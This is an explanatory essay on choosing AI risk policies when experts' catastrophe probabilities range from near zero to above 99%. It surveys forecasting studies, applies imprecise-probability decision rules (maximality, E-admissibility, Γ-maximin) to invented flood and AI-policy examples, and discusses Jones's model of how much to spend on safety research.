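# Which AI risk policies are justified across the whole range of expert credences

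## How far apart are the experts, and what can be done with the whole range?

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have very different credences that it will cause a catastrophe, from close to zero to above 99%. Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety research, whether to put special rules on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power (a compute threshold), and whether to pause the training of the most advanced, or frontier, models. A government could trust one expert, average all of them, or look for policies that are justified under every expert's credence. Decision theorists who work with imprecise probabilities take the third approach. How useful it is here depends on which outcomes the experts are assigning probabilities to and on what counts as justified.

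### What the estimates measure

The best-known early figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in AI and other sources of danger, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, with quartiles at 0.25% and 12%. Even the middle half of the AI experts therefore differed by up to a factor of 48. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, with an upper quartile of only 1%.

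The same people gave higher probabilities for a broader outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe, which this tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the forecasters' records since then haven't settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 shorter-range questions that resolved by mid-2025.

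Lohn (2026), *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reports a still larger gap. This brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts a "skeptical" group at 0.1% and a "concerned" group at 25%, a 250-fold difference. The figures are the median estimates at the start of a study from April and May 2023, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises. The organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed: eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried specialists suggested by staff at the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. The two groups therefore represent opposite ends of a debate, and the gap between them is little guide to how many people hold either view. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned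 group's had fallen to 20%, still about a 170-fold difference.

The 22 forecast the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which covers extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Matthews (2024), in Vox, describes the latter as a population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion, for a million years or more. Lohn's brief uses the narrower term "extinction" in places. The date matters at least as much as the outcome, because much of the 250-fold gap is a disagreement about this century. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%), but the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of terrible outcomes, the medians were 30% for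 the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

Estimates from surveys of the wider profession fall in between. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The question had no end date. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the wording made only a modest difference, with a median of 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other.

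The newest panel figures date from May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still an assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 2% by 2100 for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one; by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. AI experts gave 12% for a similar outcome in 2022, so these figures show no sign of a rising median, though the panels consist of different people and the comparison is loose.

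On the same panel, whether experts or superforecasters were more pessimistic depended on the event. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a higher probability (70%) than the median expert (62%).

The most extreme estimates come from well-known individuals. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several of them and pointed out that "doom" means extinction to some people and collapse or loss of control to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of these estimates directly, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some of the highest. Dates easily change in retelling. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes a forecast for "the next decade" and a few lines later gives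 it as a forecast for 2030. The most recent figure below, from October 2026, is secondhand, from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom"; no date | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety theorist | above 95% | "Doom"; no date | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
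| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | one in three | AI killing humanity; ten years | EconoTimes |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation; no date | *An International Agreement* |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist (2023) | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic"; no date | *An International Agreement* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist (August 2026) | 10–20% | "Doom"; no date | Scribner |
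| Anthropic's head of alignment science (September 2026) | above 10% | AI killing all humans; ten years | Shendruk |

Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, is at the bottom of the range. He gives no figure, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reads his view as effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs cluster around two pictures, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. If that is right, the people at the two ends have different kinds of AI in mind, so it's not surprising that their estimates are far apart.

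### Why a choice of policy needs more than this number

A policy's value depends on how much it changes the risk. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one thousandth of the world population. The result is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or at 50%. A government therefore needs each expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe under each policy it might adopt.

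The headline estimates rarely give the risk without regulation, because they include a guess about future policy. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts, one of the main sources of disagreement was how well participants expected society to respond to dangerous AI. Some members of the 2026 panel likewise expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Such an expert may give a low number because they expect regulation, so it would be a mistake to read that number as the risk without regulation and conclude that regulation is unnecessary. Turner openly made the one-in-three estimate conditional: "It depends on what we do next."

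Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking the right question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they had 272 experts judge 24 kinds of AI risk in two scenarios, one where organisations and governments carry on as they are and one where they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The panel's mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with the measures. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks the mean fell from 21% to 12%, and for competitive racing between developers from 16.6% to 7%. Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable intangible harm. That is a far lower bar than extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 3% and 0.38% from 2022. The researchers also described the measures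 only briefly, so the experts may have pictured quite different packages. The lower probabilities are evidence that experts think policy can reduce these risks, but the reductions can't be credited to any particular policy.

Opinion surveys about policy have the opposite defect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Each answer combines the respondent's views on how likely a catastrophe is, how much a slowdown would help and what its downsides would be, and nobody can separate these afterwards.

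In a hypothetical example outside AI, a town is deciding whether to spend $2 million raising its flood wall. A flood would do $100 million of damage. A policy's expected loss is its cost plus the damage multiplied by the probability of disaster under that policy. The town consults three hydrologists.

Ames puts the chance of a flood at 1% as things stand and 0.5% with the higher wall. The expected loss is then $1 million without the wall and $2.5 million with it, so Ames opposes building it. Brook puts the chance at 20% without the wall and 5% with it, which gives expected losses of $20 million and $7 million, so Brook wants it built. Cole agrees with Brook that the chance is 20% today, but thinks water would come round the side of the wall, which would lower the chance only to 19%. The expected loss would then be $20 million without the wall and $21 million with it, so Cole opposes it too.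 If the town had asked only how likely a flood is today, Brook and Cole would have seemed to agree.

An expert distribution is one hydrologist's full set of probabilities for the outcomes of every policy under consideration. The three expert distributions together form a credal set, the set of probability distributions that the town considers. The town may also add mixtures, such as one that gives Ames's and Brook's distributions half the weight each. The credal set includes disagreement about how dangerous the river is and, just as importantly, about what walls do.

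### What an average hides

The obvious alternative is to reduce the range to one number, such as the average. The average of 0.001 and 0.25 is 0.1255, a credence that neither the sceptics nor the concerned group held. Suppose a policy is worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. The concerned group would adopt it and the sceptics would reject it. A government relying on the average would go ahead, and the number would give it no sign that half of its advisers think the policy a mistake. The average also depends almost entirely on the larger estimate, so if the sceptics lowered theirs from one in a thousand to one in a million, it would fall only to about 0.125.

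A geometric mean, the square root of the product, treats the two ends more evenly and gives about 0.016. That is below 5%, so the policy now fails, even though no expert has changed their mind. The same problem occurs in real data. A government that used the 2023 survey's mean would work with 16.2%, while one that used its median would work with 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This tighter cluster doesn't help much, because the human experts still disagree as much as before.

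Lohn argues that even one expert's probability leaves out too much, and proposes splitting it into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is then the first part divided by the sum of the first two. A credence of 0.25 could come from someone with 25% certainty for, 75% against and no ignorance, or from someone with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The sceptics and the concerned group could both have 0.05% certainty of catastrophe and differ only in how strong they think the case against it is. We don't know whether this is so, because the organisers did not ask the participants the further question that would settle it. Lohn also gives rules for merging the experts' answers. Using a credal set instead means keeping the answers separate and comparing the policies under each one.

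### Four things "justified for every expert" can mean

If the experts' views are kept separate, the claim that a policy is justified across the whole range is ambiguous. Suppose the town has two more options, clearing its drains for $0.2 million and buying pumps for $1.5 million. The table shows each option's expected loss in millions of dollars, with the hydrologist's probability of a flood in brackets.

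| Option | Ames | Brook | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 (1%) | 20.0 (20%) | 20.0 (20%) |
| Clear the drains | 0.7 (0.5%) | 15.2 (15%) | 15.2 (15%) |
| Buy pumps | 2.0 (0.5%) | 13.5 (12%) | 17.5 (16%) |
| Raise the wall | 2.5 (0.5%) | 7.0 (5%) | 21.0 (19%) |

The most demanding standard is that a policy be best by each expert's credences. No policy in the table meets it, because Ames and Cole would clear the drains and Brook would raise the wall. Experts differ so much about AI that few AI policies are likely to meet it.

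A policy is robustly better if every expert expects it to do better than the status quo of adding no new policy. Clearing the drains meets this easier standard, because all three hydrologists expect it to lead to a smaller loss than doing nothing. Brook still thinks the town would give up $8.2 million by only clearing the drains, so it is not every expert's first choice.

A policy can also be E-admissible, decision theorists' term for being best on at least one expert's view. The drains are E-admissible, and so is the wall, though only Brook ranks it best.

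Finally, a policy is maximal if no single alternative beats it for every expert. The pumps are maximal, though they are nobody's first choice, because the drains beat them only for Ames and Cole and the wall beats them only for Brook. Doing nothing is the only option that is not maximal, because clearing the drains has a lower expected loss on all three views and so dominates it.

The wall shows how much these meanings can differ. It is E-admissible and maximal, so someone could truthfully say that it survives the whole range of expert opinion, even though two of the three experts expect it to leave the town worse off than doing nothing.

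## How do the three decision rules sort a list of policies?

A government that keeps a whole credal set gets a ranking of its policies from each distribution in the set, so it needs a rule for turning those rankings into a choice. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) names maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin as the three principal candidates.

The word "maximal" comes from the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 work on social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley built the idea into a theory of imprecise probabilities in 1991. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, where the E stands for "expectation", in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). The usual reference for Γ-maximin is a 1989 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. If the credal set has only one member, all three rules choose the policy with the lowest expected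 loss. With any credal set, all three rule out a policy if a single other policy does better on every distribution, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), but they differ in what else they rule out.

### The five packages

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and p is its probability under the status quo. The experts' estimates of p range from 0.001, the sceptical group's starting median in 2023, to 0.25, the concerned group's. The government can keep the status quo or adopt one of four policy packages. The packages' costs and effects are made up only to show how the rules work.

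Paying for safety research costs 0.05 units and removes 10% of the risk. Research plus a compute threshold, above which developers have to report and test their models, costs 2 units and removes 20%. Research plus licensing, which requires developers to get a permit, costs 20 units and removes 30%. Research plus a pause costs 50 units and removes 60%. The experts in the example agree on these figures and disagree only about p. Real experts also disagree about the policies' effects, especially those of a pause.

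| Package | Expected loss | At p = 0.001 | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1000p | 1.00 | 50.00 | 250.00 |
| Research | 0.05 + 900p | 0.95 | 45.05 | 225.05 |
| Threshold | 2 + 800p | 2.80 | 42.00 | 202.00 |
| Licensing | 20 + 700p | 20.70 | 55.00 | 195.00 |
| Pause | 50 + 400p | 50.40 | 70.00 | 150.00 |

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007), a survey of the rules, assumes that the decision doesn't influence the uncertain event, as with a bet on a coin. An AI policy, however, is meant to influence the event. The standard theory still applies if the uncertainty is about which packages would prevent a catastrophe. Of the catastrophes that would happen under the status quo, 40% would happen whatever the government did, and only a pause would prevent another 30%. Either a pause or licensing would prevent a further 10%,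 and a pause, licensing or the threshold would each prevent the next 10%. Research alone would be enough to prevent the last 10%. The government's choice affects how much it loses but not which of these cases it is in.

### Maximality

Write L(a, P) for the expected loss of policy a on distribution P, A for the list of available policies and C for the credal set. A policy a is maximal, or undominated, if

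$$\text{there is no } b \in A \text{ such that } L(b,P) < L(a,P) \text{ for every } P \in C$$

We check this by comparing the packages in pairs. Each expected loss in the table is a straight line in p, so if one package has a lower expected loss than another at both ends of the range, it also does everywhere in between. Research has a lower expected loss than doing nothing at p = 0.001 (0.95 against 1.00) and at p = 0.25 (225.05 against 250), so research dominates doing nothing. The two have the same expected loss at p = 0.0005, their break-even probability, which is half the lowest credence in the set.

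No other pair has the same package ahead at both ends of the range. Research, the threshold and licensing all beat a pause at p = 0.001 and lose to it at p = 0.25. Licensing loses to research and the threshold at the bottom of the range but beats both at the top. Four of the five packages are therefore maximal.

A list of five packages allows twenty such checks, because each pair can be checked in both directions. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, show how to halve that number. Their method first ranks the packages on any one distribution, such as p = 0.05, where the order is threshold, research, nothing, licensing, pause. A package cannot dominate one ranked above it, because it does worse on that distribution. Each pair therefore needs only one check, and the top package needs no check for whether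 another dominates it.

It is important to compare the packages one distribution at a time, because their ranges of expected loss can overlap even when every expert expects one package to do better than another. Expected losses range from 1 to 250 units for doing nothing and from 0.95 to 225.05 for research, but the expert who expects a loss of 225.05 with research expects 250 without it. Interval dominance, a weaker rule, compares only the ranges and rejects a policy when its lowest expected loss is above another policy's highest. It would keep all five packages, including doing nothing.

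### E-admissibility

A policy a is E-admissible (ties for first place count) if

$$\text{there is a } P \in C \text{ such that } L(a,P) \le L(b,P) \text{ for every } b \in A$$

To find the E-admissible packages, we calculate the values of p at which the package with the lowest expected loss changes. Research and the threshold have the same expected loss when 0.05 + 900p = 2 + 800p, which gives p = 0.0195. The threshold and the pause have the same expected loss when 2 + 800p = 50 + 400p, which gives p = 0.12. Research is therefore best from 0.001 to 0.0195, the threshold from 0.0195 to 0.12, and the pause from 0.12 upwards.

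Licensing is never best, because it beats the threshold only above p = 0.18 and the pause only below p = 0.10. It comes closest at p = 0.12, where its expected loss is 104, compared with 98 for both the threshold and the pause.

Every E-admissible policy is maximal. If a policy is best on some distribution, no rival has a lower expected loss on that distribution, so no rival can have a lower expected loss on all of them. The reverse is false, because licensing is maximal but not E-admissible. Every expert in the range thinks some other package is better than licensing, but no single package is better for all of them. Experts with credences below 0.18 prefer the threshold to licensing, those above 0.10 prefer the pause to licensing, and together these groups cover the whole range.

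Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), imagines the credal set as a committee with one member for each distribution. Under E-admissibility, each member nominates a favourite, and the government may choose any nominated policy. Under maximality, the committee rejects a policy only if every member prefers the same replacement. A maximal policy therefore needs, for each rival, some member who doesn't prefer that rival. This can be a different member each time, whereas E-admissibility requires a single member who prefers none of the rivals. The two rules always agree when there are only two policies, as Troffaes notes, because each policy then has only one rival.

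E-admissibility therefore depends on the whole list in a way that maximality does not. Licensing is E-admissible in a choice between it and any one of the other packages, because some experts in the range think it the better of the two, but it is not E-admissible when all five packages are on the list. Bradley counts this against the rule, on the grounds that someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be able to choose steak when all three are on the menu. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, sees nothing wrong with it, because choosing an E-admissible option commits someone only to the view that it is best on one of the probabilities they haven't ruled out, and which option is best on a given probability depends on what else is available.

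Before the rule can be used for policy advice, someone has to decide what goes on the list. If a government considers a pause politically impossible and removes it, licensing becomes the best package for every expert whose credence is above 0.18 and so becomes E-admissible, even though nobody has changed their mind about the risk or about licensing.

Neither maximality nor E-admissibility narrows the list very far, and a small difference at one end of the range can keep a poor policy on it. If one more expert joined with p = 0.0004, the expected loss on that expert's view would be 0.40 for doing nothing and 0.41 for research. Doing nothing would then be both maximal and E-admissible because of a difference of 0.01 units, even though it is worse by almost 25 units at the other end of the range. Bradley gives a similar example with bets on a coin and concludes that maximality is necessary for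 a reasonable choice but not sufficient.

### Γ-maximin

Maximality and E-admissibility usually leave several policies standing. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that such rules need some further convention for selecting among the survivors, and there are several, including one based on regret. Γ-maximin normally gives a single answer. For each policy, find the distribution in the credal set on which its expected loss is highest, then choose the policy for which this highest figure is lowest:

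$$\text{choose the } a \in A \text{ that minimises } \max_{P \in C} L(a,P)$$

The "maximin" in the name comes from gains, where one maximises the minimum. Statisticians who work with losses call the same rule Γ-minimax.

Every package in the example does worst at p = 0.25, so the last column of the first table gives each package's worst expected loss. The pause has the lowest, at 150. The next table compares the three rules and gives the probability at which each package breaks even with doing nothing.

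| Package | Better than nothing above | Best for | Maximal | E-admissible | Γ-maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | no p in the range | no | no | no |
| Research | 0.0005 | 0.001 to 0.0195 | yes | yes | no |
| Threshold | 0.01 | 0.0195 to 0.12 | yes | yes | no |
| Licensing | 0.067 | no p in the range | yes | no | no |
| Pause | 0.083 | 0.12 to 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |

Only research is robustly better than the status quo. The pause passes all three decision rules, since it is maximal, E-admissible and the Γ-maximin choice, but every expert with p below 0.083 expects it to do more harm than good.

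In this example the Γ-maximin choice depends entirely on the highest credence, so a hundred more experts at 0.001 would not change it. If the highest credence fell to 0.10, the choice would be the threshold, and below 0.0195 it would be research. Troffaes notes that as experts' credences converge and the credal set shrinks, the lists of maximal and E-admissible policies can only get shorter, while the Γ-maximin choice can switch to a policy the government had previously passed over. With a range of 0.001 to 0.10, both lists contain only research and the threshold.

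Γ-maximin doesn't always lead to the most drastic policy. In the flood example, a town using it would clear the drains, because that option's worst expected loss, $15.2 million, is the lowest of the four. The wall has the highest, $21 million, because of Cole's doubts about it. The pause ranks first in the AI example partly because every expert there agrees that it works.

A Γ-maximin choice is always maximal, provided the credal set includes its end points. If a rival had a lower expected loss on every distribution, its worst expected loss would also be lower, so the original option would not have been the Γ-maximin choice. But a Γ-maximin choice need not be E-admissible. Troffaes gives an example with six options and a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either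 way. The third is the Γ-maximin choice because it has the highest worst-case expected payoff, but it is not the best of the six at any probability in the range.

Γ-maximin has a further oddity, which Bradley illustrates with bets on a coin about which nothing is known. Bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The worst expected payoff is zero for c and £2 for d, so a gambler using Γ-maximin chooses d. Now suppose a fair die is also rolled. If the roll is odd, the chosen bet pays as before. If it is even, the gambler gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whichever bet they chose. The worst expected payoffs are now £3 for c and £1 for d, so the gambler switches to c, even though the choice only matters after an odd roll, when both bets pay exactly as before.

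The switch happens because the £6 prize protects the gambler against tails, which was the worst case for c. A government's worst-case ranking of two AI policies could similarly reverse because of an unrelated programme that pays off in the same circumstances as one of them. The reversal is reasonable if the government wants to limit its worst expected result overall, since it should then take the other programme into account. But if it only wants to know which of the two policies is better, the reversal makes Γ-maximin a poor guide.

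### Drawing lots between policies

There is another way to see what is wrong with licensing. Suppose the government could draw lots, with a 75% chance of adopting the threshold and a 25% chance of adopting the pause. The expected loss of the lottery would be

$$0.75\,(2 + 800p) + 0.25\,(50 + 400p) = 14 + 700p$$

The expected loss of licensing is 20 + 700p. The lottery removes the same share of the risk, and its expected loss is 6 units lower at every p, so it dominates licensing. Any lottery with a chance of a pause between about 14% and 37%, and the threshold otherwise, also has a lower expected loss than licensing across the whole range.

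Schervish and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a policy is not best on any distribution in the credal set, then some lottery over the policies that are best on at least one distribution has a lower expected loss on all of them. One version of the theorem requires the credal set to be convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and closed (it includes its boundary). The range from 0.001 to 0.25, including both ends, meets both conditions.

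Comparing policies two at a time leaves licensing on the list, because no single package beats it for everyone. If every possible lottery is added to the list, one of them does beat licensing for everyone, so the same comparison removes it. By the theorem, maximality and E-admissibility always give the same answer when the credal set is closed and convex and all lotteries are available.

E-admissibility and pairwise comparison with lotteries can still give different results if the credal set is not closed. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three possible states of the world and three options. The first option always pays 0.2. The second pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise. The third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. The credal set is missing part of its edge, and the third option would be tied for best only on the missing part. E-admissibility therefore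 rules out the third option, because it is not best under any distribution in the set. Pairwise comparison does not rule it out, because no lottery over the other two options beats it under every distribution in the set. This exception matters little for expert panels, because a finite list of expert distributions, together with all their mixtures, always forms a closed set.

A more practical objection is that governments don't choose AI policy by lottery. Walley thought it reasonable to treat lotteries as available. Levi replies that they rarely are, and that if they always were, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Bradley asks why a lottery that isn't on offer should count against an option that is. If such lotteries don't count, licensing stays on the list, because the government has no available alternative that every expert prefers.

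Levi's reason for rejecting options like licensing doesn't depend on lotteries. Levi argues that nobody should choose an option that isn't best on any probability they still take seriously, just as nobody should accept a statement they have ruled out as impossible. Levi adds that maximality throws away information about how good the options are. For example, someone with no information about the odds might be offered two bets on opposite outcomes, with the option of refusing both. If each bet wins 55 dollars or loses 45, refusing is never best, because at least one of the bets always has a positive expected value. If each bet instead wins 45 or loses 55, refusing is best when the odds are close to even. Maximality permits refusing in both cases, without distinguishing between them.

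If licensing cost 10 units instead of 20, it would be the best package for every expert with p between 0.08 and 0.133. At any price between 14 and 27 units, it is maximal but not the best package for any expert. An adviser who reports only that licensing is maximal says the same thing at 10 units as at 20 and omits that, at 20, it is at least 6 units too expensive to be any expert's best package.

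Levi's rule is more informative about licensing, but it doesn't determine what the government should do instead. An expert with a credence of 0.01 would replace licensing with research, one at 0.05 with the threshold, and one at 0.20 with a pause. They all regard licensing as a mistake, but a government that drops it still has to deal with their original disagreement, so it makes sense to report both verdicts.

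### Adding mixtures of experts

So far p could take any value from 0.001 to 0.25, but a real panel has a limited number of members. Suppose there are only two, a sceptic at 0.001 and a worried expert at 0.25. The sceptic ranks research first and the worried expert ranks a pause first. Neither ranks the threshold first, so it isn't E-admissible on this two-member credal set.

Mixing the two experts' distributions, with 60% of the weight on the sceptic and 40% on the worried expert, gives p = 0.1006. The threshold is then clearly best, with an expected loss of 82.48, compared with 90.24 for the pause, 90.42 for licensing and 90.59 for research. It stays best whenever the worried expert has between about 8% and 47% of the weight. An even split falls just outside this range. It gives p = 0.1255, and the pause then has an expected loss of 100.2, compared with 102.4 for the threshold.

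Whether the threshold is E-admissible therefore depends on whether mixtures belong in the credal set. Maximality and Γ-maximin give the same results either way, because a policy's expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its expected losses on the distributions being mixed. If research has a lower expected loss than doing nothing under both experts' distributions, it also has a lower expected loss under any mixture of the two. And because an average can't exceed the larger of the two losses, adding mixtures never raises a policy's worst expected loss.

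The case for including mixtures is that a government may not know which expert to believe. A government that gives the worried expert a 40% chance of being right has a credence of 0.1006, which nobody on the panel holds. Levi holds that credal sets should always be convex, meaning that they include every mixture of their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) connects this with his view that one person can be conflicted about probabilities in the same way as a group.

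The lottery test gives another reason. On the two-member set without mixtures, the threshold and licensing are both maximal, and neither is E-admissible. But both experts would prefer the 75/25 lottery to licensing, whereas no lottery between their first choices, research and a pause, gives both of them a lower expected loss than the threshold. The chance of a pause would have to be below 4% to do so for the sceptic and above 30% to do so for the worried expert. Adding the mixtures distinguishes the two policies, because the threshold becomes E-admissible and licensing does not.

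The argument against using a mixture is that it can contain beliefs that every expert rejects. The encyclopedia gives an example with two events, X and Y. One person gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3, and both think the events are independent, so learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Averaging the two distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2. The probability of both happening is then 5/18, slightly higher than the 1/4 it would be if the events were still independent. Under the mixture, seeing X happen is evidence that the person with the higher probabilities was right, so it makes Y more likely.

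Kyburg argues in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* that sets that don't include every mixture of their members may be just as easy to work with and would avoid difficulties of this kind. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane develop a theory of choice for such sets in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. An acceptable option must still be best according to some member of the set, but the set no longer has to be convex. If two events are independent according to every member, information about one has no value in this theory for a decision that depends only on the other.

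This problem can't arise in the five-package example, because the losses depend on a single probability. It could arise if a government planned to watch for one kind of AI accident before deciding how to guard against another. Even if two experts both considered the accidents unrelated, a government using mixtures of their probabilities could still decide to pay for the monitoring.

Mixtures also work here only because everyone agrees that a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose the experts also disagreed about how bad a catastrophe would be, and the government tried to settle on one compromise probability and one compromise loss. The encyclopedia reports a 1989 result by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that, unless the government adopts one expert's own probabilities and values, in some cases every expert will prefer one option while another scores better under the compromise.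 Keeping the experts' distributions separate, each with its own figure for the loss, avoids this because a policy that does better on every expert's own figures still counts as better.

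## Is more money for safety research worth it on every expert's view?

In the invented example, safety research was the only package that beat the status quo for every expert, but the experts there all agreed on what it would achieve. With a real budget they may not. Let p₀ be an expert's probability of catastrophe without the extra spending, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss from a catastrophe and c the cost. The spending is robustly better than the status quo if

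$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c \quad \text{on every expert's figures}$$

The gap between p₀ and p₁ is the expert's credence in a catastrophe multiplied by the share of that risk the money would remove. The expert with the smallest product decides whether the spending passes, and that may not be the expert with the lowest credence. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks a research programme would remove a fifth of it expects a reduction of 0.02 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, but thinks the problem is so hard that the programme would remove only 1/2,000 of it, expects a reduction of 0.01 points, so the budget can fail on this expert's view even if it passes on the first's.

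### Jones's estimate of the right budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) makes the most direct attempt to work out a budget. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that comes to 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how effective the spending is.

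Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so a similar effort could be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to Covid. The comparison is unlikely to persuade a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.1%, about a third of the Covid figure.

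In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After T years the catastrophe either happens or the danger is over. If society spends a share s of GDP on the problem every year until then, the probability of extinction falls from δ₀ to

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

Here φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of this removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. The model gives no weight to future generations. At the best budget, another dollar spent on safety brings as much benefit as another dollar of consumption.

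| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
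| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so a small budget was hardly ever best. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the share of runs with a best budget of at least 1% of GDP rose to 86.5%. Jones also concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% is justified in most of the cases considered.

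"Most cases" is a weaker standard than "every expert". In the model, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones gives the example of a 0.1% risk with everything else at the baseline, and 0.1% was the sceptical group's starting estimate in 2023. The best amount is also zero if either measure of effectiveness is five times smaller.

Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost nearly 1.6 years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Jones values removing the entire removable half of the risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP, less than half of what the budget costs. The March 2025 version of the model seems to mix its units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but counting ten years' spending as if it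 lasted one year.

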